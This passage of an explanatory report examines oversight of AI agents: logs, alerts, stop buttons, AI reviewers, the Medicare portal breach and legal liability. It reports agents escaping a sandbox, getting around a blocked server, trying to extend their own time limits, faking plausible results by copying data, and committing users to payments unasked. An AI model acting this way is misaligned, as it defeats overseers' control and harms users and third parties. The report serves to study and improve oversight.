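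The formula assumes that harm builds up at a steady rate. It doesn't fit an agent that e-mails a confidential file to a stranger, because even instant detection comes too late. Such actions need a block or an approval beforehand.

### From the log to the alert

Someone investigating a wrong booking needs a log that shows which agent made the booking and when, which version of the model and instructions the agent ran on, what it sent to the haulier and what came back. The software around the model should write this log, because the agent may misreport its own work. The log should also include the haulier's confirmation, because an agent can report "booked for Thursday" when the haulier's system has recorded Friday.

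Few people could read an agent's complete log while the agent is working. Passi and Singh cite a study of Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents, in which researchers asked the system which two birthplaces of US presidents lie farthest apart from west to east. To answer this one question, the agents exchanged 90 messages containing 7,230 words, which would take about half an hour to read. Software therefore has to pick out what a person should look at.

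| What triggers an alert | Example | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A broken rule | The agent tries to open a forbidden folder | Covers only rules that somebody wrote down |
| Unusual volume | Bookings double within an hour | A busy day looks the same |
| Repeated refusals | A website rejects 30 requests, then accepts one | Broken links also cause refusals |
| Bad outcomes | Hauliers report more failed deliveries | Comes after the harm |
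| An AI reviewer's judgment | A refund contradicts the customer's own message | The reviewer makes mistakes too |

An alert needs a recipient who is on duty, understands it and has the authority to stop the agent. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), Australia's cybersecurity and electronic intelligence agency, recommends live monitoring, alerts, logs and a way to halt agents (ASD, 2026), but an organisation can have all four and still react slowly. In a lawsuit against OpenAI, California's attorney general alleges that on 20 September 2026 the company detected within minutes that an agent had escaped its sandbox. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, the attorney general also alleges that the training run continued for another two hours before human reviewers stepped in. No court has tested the claim.

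Software could halt the agent as soon as an alert arrives and let a person decide later whether to restart it. This is worthwhile when

p × L × w > (1 − p) × C

where p is the chance that the alert is genuine, L is the loss per minute, w is how many minutes a person would take to respond, and C is the cost of stopping an agent that was working properly. If one alert in five is genuine, the retailer loses £12 a minute and a false stop costs £50, then waiting half an hour for a person costs £72 on average and stopping at once costs £40. If someone always responds within five minutes, waiting costs only £12, and the retailer should let that person decide. An automatic stop may therefore make sense at night but not during the day.

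### Why a stop button can fail

A stop works reliably only if the agent cannot interfere with it. Sakana's research system could try to extend its own time limit because it had access to the code that set the limit. The *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) advises developers to build shutdown controls into the surrounding system, outside the agent's reasoning. For example, the retailer could cancel the agent's password at the booking service. The agent could then make no more bookings there, whatever its model produced.

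A stop button can also stop less than the person pressing it expects. It may close the chat window while a scheduled task keeps running, or halt one agent but not the helpers it has started. Requests that have already reached another company will go through unless somebody there cancels them. The only way to find out what the button stops is to press it during a drill and check what is still running.

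Stopping an agent partway through a job can itself cause harm. If someone halts a payroll agent after it has paid 140 of 300 employees, the other 160 go without their wages if it stays off, and the first 140 are paid twice if it restarts from the top of the list. To avoid both problems, the software should pause only between payments, keep a list of completed payments outside the agent, and resume with the 141st employee. Staff also need a manual procedure for making the remaining payments in case they cannot trust the agent to resume.

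Many problems need a milder response than stopping the agent completely. Bengio and colleagues describe a "containment ladder" from IBM's AGENTSAFE framework, which starts with slowing the agent's tool calls, then isolating sensitive resources, and in critical cases shutting the agent down permanently. Slowing the retailer's agent from ten bookings a minute to one would reduce the loss from £12 a minute to £1.20 while somebody investigates. These milder steps suit a mistake in the data better than a suspected attack, where a single action may be enough to cause the harm.

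### Undoing what the agent did

Stopping an agent does not undo what it has already done. In the four hours before anyone noticed the date problem, the retailer's agent made 2,400 bookings, 72 of them wrong. Restoring the morning's backup would erase all 2,400 from the retailer's records, including the 2,328 correct ones, but the hauliers would still have them in their own systems. The retailer needs to find the 72 wrong bookings in its log, cancel each one with the haulier, make a new booking and tell the customer.

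Developers can make an agent's actions easier to reverse by grouping those that belong together. Bengio and colleagues report that Google Cloud has proposed "agent undo stacks", which bundle actions into chunks that software can reverse as a unit. If one chunk contains a cancellation, a new booking and a charge, the software would reverse all three together. But a reversal can fail, for example because another customer has taken the old slot.

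An agent can harm people who never dealt with it. In August 2026 an AI assistant altered an Australian gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed, according to news reports that ASD (2026) relays in a separate notice. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not reverse this. The user had not explicitly approved either action. The agent's owner may never hear about such harm, so the gym's log is more likely to reveal it.

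Bengio and colleagues assign the job of reversing an agent's effects to whoever controls the environment where it runs, which may be the deployer, the platform provider or both. That is sensible for files and databases inside the environment, but it does not help much with the gym's waiting list, which only the gym can correct.

### A correct number from the wrong method

The alerts above work best when something visibly goes wrong, but an agent can also produce a plausible result by an unacceptable method. Passi and Singh encountered this problem during their fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory. In one task, an agent had to use video of fruit flies to compare their speed with a small light on and off, first calculating averages for each fly and then averaging across the group.

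The agent returned a file with numbers inside the accepted range, and the scientists at first believed it had succeeded. When they reviewed its steps, they found that it had taken one fly with plentiful data and copied that fly's data to the rest of the group. The lead researcher, whom the primer calls Ryo, described the result as "numerically right but methodologically wrong".

The shortcut worked only because that fly happened to move at close to the average speed. In another group, the chosen fly might be twice as fast as the rest. Duplicated data also hide how much the flies differ, which a scientist needs to know before drawing a conclusion from the average. The team could now easily catch a repeat by having software flag flies with identical figures, but it knows to run that test only because someone read how the agent worked.

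The case illustrates Passi and Singh's point that people cannot intervene usefully without knowledge, observation and control. The scientists had no reason to correct anything based on the final averages alone. In the systems Passi and Singh observed, developers put most effort into intervention and sometimes control, partly because adding a confirmation prompt is easier than designing a usable account of what the agent has done.

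They also divide oversight into three practices, according to when people do it. In steering, a user sets limits and gives directions before the agent starts. Real-time monitoring happens while the agent runs, and auditing happens afterwards.

People who steer an agent must decide how much to explain. The laboratory's team debated whether to give agents only the goal and the data, or also the intermediate steps and helper programs. A sparse request leaves the agent to choose its own method. A very detailed one can do so much of the work in advance that it no longer tests the agent, and in everyday use, writing it would take up much of the time that delegation saves. In a small experiment, the agent did slightly worse with the sparse request, while the detailed one cost more to run.

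Passi and Singh recommend showing the person monitoring an agent a few signs they can act on, rather than every internal detail. Another of the laboratory's tasks was to label when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was swinging. A walking fly's left and right legs alternate, so Ryo plotted the positions of both. If the two lines had risen and fallen together, he would have known within seconds that something was wrong with the data.

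Even a good sign misses some errors. The laboratory's agents move data between Python, which counts from zero, and MATLAB, which counts from one. If an agent overlooks the difference, every label shifts by one video frame, but the program runs without an error message and the plot still looks right. A short test video with known labels would expose the shift, which is a reason to combine live signs with tests that have known answers.

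This fieldwork covers only one laboratory and does not measure how often agents take shortcuts. The team examined the agents' work after each run rather than watching them continuously, so its experience is better evidence about audits than about live monitoring.

### AI systems that review agents

Another way to deal with long logs is to have a second AI system read them. It can check an action before it takes effect, as Anthropic's automated reviewer of dangerous commands does, or examine the whole trace afterwards. It usually reads the user's request, the agent's tool calls and their results, and sometimes the agent's written reasoning. Bengio and colleagues describe auxiliary agents in IBM's framework that run beside the main agent, so that people don't have to rely on what the main agent reports about itself.

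When the reviewer finds a problem, it should send a person the suspicious action, the rule or request it seems to conflict with, and a link to the relevant part of the log. With only a risk score, the person would have to repeat the search. A summary alone can mislead, especially if an attacker has influenced it. Bengio and colleagues cite Google DeepMind researchers who anticipate attacks designed to show human reviewers harmless-looking summaries.

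Making the reviewer more sensitive reduces misses but increases false alarms. The figures below are for a company whose agents take 10,000 actions a day, ten of them harmful.

| Setting | Harmful actions caught | Harmless actions flagged | Alerts that are genuine | Staff time at five minutes per alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive (catches 90%, flags 1% of harmless actions) | 9 | 100 | 8% | About 9 hours |
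| Strict (catches 70%, flags 0.1% of harmless actions) | 7 | 10 | 41% | About 1 hour 25 minutes |

The sensitive setting catches two more harmful actions but takes more than seven extra hours of work. This is worthwhile if the harm from each of those actions would exceed the value of nearly four hours of staff time. The benefit may be smaller, because people who see 11 false alarms for every genuine alert tend to stop investigating properly. The company could use the sensitive setting for payments and deletions and the strict one for everything else.

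An AI reviewer may share the agent's blind spots, particularly if both run on the same model. Suppose four of every ten harmful actions come from a misunderstanding the two share, and the reviewer misses all four. If it catches 90% of the other six, it catches about 54% overall. A test with planted errors might still show a 90% catch rate, because the people who invent the errors do not share the model's misunderstanding. To find what the reviewer misses, people have to check a random sample of the actions it did not flag.

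Using a different model to review an agent's work may help, though models from different companies can learn the same mistakes from similar data. Giving the reviewer different information is often more effective. A reviewer that compares a payment with the original invoice can catch a wrong amount that it would probably accept if it read only the agent's explanation.

The agent's written reasoning is useful evidence, but it can leave out what influenced an action. Passi and Singh consider explanations that a model writes after the event a poor substitute for proper records. A worrying sentence in the reasoning is worth investigating, but the absence of one does not show that the agent behaved well. The agent's tool calls and their effects are better evidence of what it did.

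### Whether AI must oversee AI

Emre Kazim, who runs a company that sells AI governance software, argues that people can no longer supervise AI one decision at a time. In SiliconANGLE's *Human-in-the-loop has hit the wall* (2026), he gives the example of a fraud-detection model that may assess millions of transactions an hour, so fast that a failure causes harm before a person reviews it. He proposes that AI systems continuously monitor other AI systems and report serious risks to people, who would set the rules and be accountable for the results.

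A rough calculation supports his point about volume. If a company's agents completed 1,000 jobs a day and each left a log as long as Magentic-One's, reading a day's logs would take about 500 hours, which is a full day's work for more than 60 people. Regulators have a similar problem. Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that regulators who check only occasionally are poorly equipped to oversee agents or to intervene in what they do.

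Critics compare using AI to oversee AI to letting the police govern themselves. Kazim replies that the comparison holds only if the oversight is opaque and the AI monitors itself. He wants an independent reviewer, limits set by people, and actions that people can inspect and reverse. These conditions are sensible, but he gives no error rates for systems that meet them. Independence is also hard to establish when so many products run on the same few models.

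Bengio and colleagues write that the companies building the most advanced models increasingly use AI to oversee AI, including in safety tests, and that their staff may struggle to understand and verify this oversight. Adding a third system to check the second doesn't solve the problem, because the third also needs checking. At some point people have to test a reviewer against cases whose answers they have established themselves, and that becomes harder as the work gets more difficult to judge.

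Much of the fast oversight that AI agents need can be done without other AI. An ordinary program that enforced Knight Capital's $2 million limit could have blocked its runaway orders at full speed. AI reviewers are most useful where nobody can write an exact rule and there is too much for people to read. Even there, people have to choose what the reviewer looks for, check samples of its work and decide what to do about serious alerts.

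### The Medicare portal

An incident in Australia shows how long it can take to detect what an agent has done. In June 2026 OpenAI had an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, research public medical spending. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance programme, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in parliament.

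The agent got the portal's server to carry out its instructions without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, and created a small test file. *Albanese calls OpenAI agent's Medicare breach 'unacceptable'* (Jose and Thomas, 2026) reports that Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said the portal had blocked the agent but the agent found a way around the block. The portal holds aggregated figures, not individual medical histories, and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records.

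| Date (2026, Australian time) | Event | Days since the access |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI e-mails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff see the e-mail | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm that the portal has a vulnerability | 88 |
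| 24 September | The government announces the breach | 97 |

OpenAI found the Medicare access in a retrospective review of billions of evaluation and training runs. Its records were good enough to reconstruct what had happened, but no alert had led anyone to act on them in June. An alert for repeated refusals followed by success might have caught the access the same day, either at OpenAI or at Services Australia, whose systems had also failed to detect it. OpenAI also noticed the Hugging Face attack only well after it was over, according to people quoted in iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*.

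The harm-before-a-stop formula would understate the risk here. The agent's visit was short, so a faster stop might have changed little. But the flaw was still there when the agency checked in September, and anyone else who found it before then could have exploited it.

OpenAI sent its warning to a public inbox for reporting security problems, where staff saw it almost 36 hours later during a daily check. Another week passed before the prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator heard about it. A phone call to the agency's 24-hour security centre would probably have been quicker. OpenAI has since apologised and announced an Australian task force to help prevent further attacks, according to The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026).

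When OpenAI discovered the breach, AI companies did not have to report such incidents. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that in November the government accepted a review recommending compulsory reporting. Companies would have to report within set time limits, according to Știrile ProTV's *Premierul Australiei vrea sancțiuni penale pentru companiile de IA care încalcă regulile*. If a three-day limit had applied from 12 August, Services Australia would have learned of the breach about 26 days sooner. That would still have been 57 days after the agent got in, because a reporting deadline can only start once somebody notices the incident.

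## Who is answerable for what an agent does

In the Medicare incident, OpenAI had trained the model, built the agent and chosen the task, so there was little doubt about who had to explain it. With many other agents, one company develops the model, another builds the agent around it, a third deploys it, and an employee or customer tells it what to do. An agent has no money to pay compensation and no licence to lose, so when it causes harm, the law has to assign responsibility to one or more of these parties.

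### One sponsorship, four parties

*Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) recounts a case that the *New York Times* reported in March 2026. Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it negotiated with a Swiss businessman and agreed that Heyneman would pay 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000, for a corporate sponsorship. When he said he could not pay, the organisers threatened to bar him. He eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend.

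| Party | What it controls | What could have prevented the promise |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | How the model treats a vague goal | Training it to ask before it commits anyone to a payment |
| Agent builder | Tools, standing instructions and checkpoints | Requiring approval for every financial commitment |
| Deployer | Permissions, budget and working hours | Setting a spending limit, or not running the agent overnight |
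| User | The request | Saying that he would not pay for a place |

Heyneman was both deployer and user. In a company, the employer would set the budget and an employee would type the request.

Yao's main question is where the agent departed from the task its user authorised. Writing to the organisers was part of that task, but buying a sponsorship was not. The log can show whether the agent proposed the sponsorship to Heyneman or chose it alone. The agent builder was probably best placed to prevent the promise, because requiring approval would have worked however vague the request was. If the product had an approval setting and Heyneman had switched it off, he would bear much more of the responsibility.

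The businessman may have had no way of knowing that the agent had exceeded its instructions. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), an order binds the deployer if the agent is the deployer's instrument and acts within its scope. A court would have to decide whether "scope" means what Heyneman wanted or what the agent appeared entitled to do.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) argues that a developer or deployer cannot defend itself by saying that nobody could have foreseen what the agent would do, because the legal test is whether someone could foresee the kind of harm, not exactly how it would happen. After so many published incidents, a deployer should know that agents sometimes exceed their instructions. A California law, AB 316, also prevents anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from using its autonomy alone as a defence. But Yao points out that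 foreseeability cannot settle how much each of the four parties should pay if they could all foresee the general danger.

Responsibility depends partly on who controls the agent. *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (2026) describes a range from chatbots, where the user directs the work and usually answers for the result, to fully autonomous systems, where the focus is on what the manufacturer could foresee. An agent can move along this range during a single job. Some agents start helper agents without asking the user or showing what the helpers do. *Operational Agency* (2026) argues that a developer who designs an agent this way cannot escape liability by blaming the user for not intervening. A user who deliberately gives the agent a malicious instruction has a much weaker case for avoiding liability.

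### The moral crumple zone

Blame often falls on the person closest to the accident. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) calls someone a moral crumple zone if they are blamed for an automated system's failure despite having had little control over it. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, though a moral crumple zone protects the system's reputation.

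At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error, although the plant's design had given the operators wrong information.

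The crash of Air France Flight 447 shows that handing control to a person does not always prevent an accident. In 2009, while the plane was over the Atlantic, its speed sensors froze and the autopilot passed control to the pilots, two of whom had mostly flown highly automated aircraft. The plane crashed less than five minutes later, killing all 228 people on board. Under the certification rules that Elish describes, an autopilot has worked correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so any later failure looks like the pilot's.

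In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Uber's software had failed to recognise her, and the Volvo's own emergency braking did not work while that software was driving. Within days, the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault, but would not rule out charges against the safety driver.

Operators in such cases may still have made mistakes. The safety driver had been glancing down, and the Three Mile Island operators made the accident worse. Elish objects to treating those mistakes as the whole explanation. She also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25 radiation machine, whose faulty software caused massive overdoses in the 1980s. After months of inquiries, investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer before the public learned of the accidents. Her essay is about public blame and does not examine legal liability.

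Passi and Singh warn that people who use agents could end up in the same position. If an accounts clerk approves forty payments a day and one is fraudulent, the record will show that she approved it, but it may not show that her screen left out the supplier's change of bank details.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers, the companies that develop AI systems, to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. A system is high-risk if it is, or is a safety component of, a product covered by certain EU safety laws, or if its intended use falls in one of eight areas, such as education or the administration of justice. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) cites a European Commission estimate that 5% to 15% of AI systems on the EU market would qualify. The furniture shop's agent probably would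 not, however much autonomy it had, because classification depends on how a system is meant to be used.

Intended use is hard to define for an agent that can do almost any office task. Gardhouse and colleagues describe draft Commission guidelines from May 2026 under which a general-purpose system counts as high-risk unless its provider excludes high-risk uses in all its instructions, contracts and terms. A disclaimer will not be enough if such uses remain feasible and foreseeable.

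These duties do not apply yet. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) reports that an amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, days before most of the duties were due to start. Systems in the eight listed areas now have until 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The date for product-related systems is 2 August 2028. The duties were delayed partly because the technical standards meant to explain them were late.

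Suppose a college uses an agent to process 2,000 applications overnight. It reads each one, requests missing documents, ranks the applicants and e-mails the rejections. At 12 steps per application, the agent takes 24,000 steps before the person who oversees it arrives at work.

| What Article 14 says the overseer must be able to do | Whether she can |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | Partly: software can flag odd cases, but she cannot follow 24,000 steps |
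| Stay aware of automation bias | Yes, though awareness may not change her decisions |
| Interpret the output correctly | Only if she can see which facts led to each ranking |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output | Yes for the ranking, but not for an e-mail that an applicant has read |
| Intervene, or stop the system in a safe state | Only if the provider has built safe stopping points and she is on duty |

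She could meet most of these requirements if the agent held the rejections until somebody had reviewed them. Gardhouse and colleagues are more pessimistic, arguing that Article 14 assumes people can understand an agent's behaviour in real time and that it is technically feasible to stop or reverse its actions. Their criticism is strongest for actions that take effect immediately. For slower decisions, the Article is more flexible than they suggest, because it requires only what is "appropriate and proportionate" and allows providers to build oversight measures into the system.

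The deployer's duties are a more serious weakness. Article 26 requires the college to choose an overseer with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give her the support she needs. The college must also monitor the system and suspend it if certain risks arise. But Gardhouse and colleagues find no clear duty for deployers to implement the provider's more complex oversight measures. Even if the provider designed an excellent review screen, the college could leave the overseer no time to use it.

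The rule on automation bias has a similar mismatch. Article 14 places the duty on the provider, who controls the screen and the instructions, but the deployer controls workload, training and the working environment. Laux and Ruschemeier think it plausible to read the two Articles together, so that deployers share the duty. Enforcement would still be difficult because one wrong approval rarely proves bias. Experts would need records of many decisions, including how long each one took.

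Other parties can also escape scrutiny. Providers depend on model developers to tell them about a model's weaknesses, but Gardhouse and colleagues consider the required disclosures too thin for overseeing agents. Companies that make only the tools an agent uses largely fall outside the Act. People harmed by an agent cannot sue under the Act itself, so enforcement depends on authorities that are short of specialists. The EU's AI Office had 125 staff for all its work in late 2025.

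### Decisions that need a person

Data-protection law already limits what the college can leave to its agent. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Bristows' *Spotlight on Agentic AI* lists three exceptions: the person explicitly consents, the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, or a law authorises it. Anyone subject to such a decision can challenge it and have a human review it.

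A decision can still fall under this rule even if a person signs it. If the agent rejects 1,800 applicants and an official chooses among the other 200, no person has considered the 1,800. If the official approves all 1,800 rejections in three hours, each applicant gets an average of six seconds. To be really involved, a person must see the relevant evidence, have time to consider it and be able to change the result before it takes effect.

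Spain's data-protection authority, the AEPD, addresses agents in its guide *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026). The organisation that deploys an agent and determines why and how it processes personal data remains responsible, according to Inside Privacy's *Spanish Supervisory Authority Issues Detailed Guidance on Agentic AI and GDPR Compliance*. Whether Article 22 of the GDPR applies depends on a decision's effects and on how meaningful the human intervention is, not simply on the use of an agent. The AEPD also lists shifting all responsibility to the user or human supervisor as a threat that organisations should guard against.

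Linklaters' *Agentic AI and data protection guidance from the Spanish AEPD* summarises the guide's "rule of 2", which says that, without safeguards, an agent should not process uncontrolled information, access sensitive information and act automatically at the same time. The college's agent does all three, because applicants write the documents it reads, their files may contain medical details, and it sends e-mails itself. Requiring approval before it sends anything would add a safeguard, but approvals given in six seconds would add little protection.

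The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees EU institutions, expects people to become "shepherds of AI agents", according to Mondaq's *Approaches of Turkish and International Authorities to Agentic AI*. It insists that they must keep control of their actions and remain accountable for their decisions. Britain's rules on automated decisions are now more permissive than the EU's. Its regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, still expects organisations to consider how people can contest an agent's decisions and how staff can intervene meaningfully, according to NAVEX's *ICO report agentic AI opportunities and risks* (2026). The regulator began consulting on draft guidance about automated decisions in March 2026.

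### Whether existing law is enough

Yao argues that the law already has the concepts it needs. Courts have long divided responsibility among employers, contractors and professional advisers by asking who controlled the work, who relied on whose expertise, and who departed from the agreed task. With a good log, they could ask the same questions about an agent.

Some early rulings point in this direction. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), which *Law at the Speed of AI* cites, a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), an American court found that lawyers had abandoned their role as gatekeepers when they filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. In *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), another American court allowed a claim that a supplier of AI screening software had acted as the employer's agent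 in the legal sense to proceed, but did not establish that the supplier was liable.

These rulings make it harder for a company or professional to blame the software. But they concern chatbots and screening software, and none decides who pays when an AI agent takes a harmful action that nobody approved. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* calls the legal division of liability "the open question of the decade". California's pending lawsuit against OpenAI deals more directly with agents' conduct.

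Even if courts can answer that question, they usually answer it after the harm, and only if somebody can afford to bring a case. Expert evidence about an agent's log could easily cost more than the 4,000 euros Heyneman paid, and victims of Robodebt waited years for a remedy. Existing law can therefore settle who pays for harm, but it is less effective at ensuring that an overseer has a working stop button beforehand. The two approaches can support each other, and Gardhouse and colleagues, despite their criticism of the AI Act, also want regulators to draw on contract, tort and financial law.

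Binding rules apply even to companies that would rather not comply, but they take time. Article 14 will first apply more than three years after the AI Act entered into force. Voluntary guidance, such as Singapore's framework, can change within months, but companies can ignore it. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models falls between the two. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that follows the code is presumed to comply with the corresponding parts of the Act. Gardhouse and colleagues count 24 signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, while Meta has refused to sign. They also note that the code treats loss of control as a serious risk but does not discuss emergency stops for agents.

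Voluntary guidance may still matter in court. *Law at the Speed of AI* explains that courts weigh the burden of an available precaution against the seriousness of the harm. Once public guidance recommends an easy precaution, such as a spending cap, a deployer will find it harder to justify omitting it.

### When it is fair to hold an overseer responsible

Passi and Singh recommend that deployers assign oversight only to people with the time, training, authority and expertise to intervene meaningfully. An organisation can check this before it assigns anyone. Suppose the accounts clerk needs six minutes to compare a payment with its invoice and look into anything odd. Forty payments then take four hours. If her manager allows one hour, she has 90 seconds for each, and the manager has in effect decided that most of them won't be checked properly.

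The clerk's training should include practice at finding errors and stopping the agent, so that she does not do either for the first time in an emergency. She also needs the original invoice and the supplier's previous bank details, not just the agent's summary. She should be able to stop the agent without first asking someone whose targets depend on keeping it running. The operators at Three Mile Island had neither the information nor the authority to correct what was going wrong.

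If she has all of this and approves payments without looking at them, it is fair to hold her responsible for that failure. The builder is still responsible for a defective agent, and the deployer for the permissions it gave the agent.

The clerk also needs protection when she stops the agent and turns out to be wrong. If only one alert in five is genuine, she will be wrong four times out of five when she stops the agent at every alert, even if that is the right policy. If her bonus depends on how many payments go out on time, she will learn to let alerts pass, and whoever designed the bonus should share the blame for the fraud she misses.
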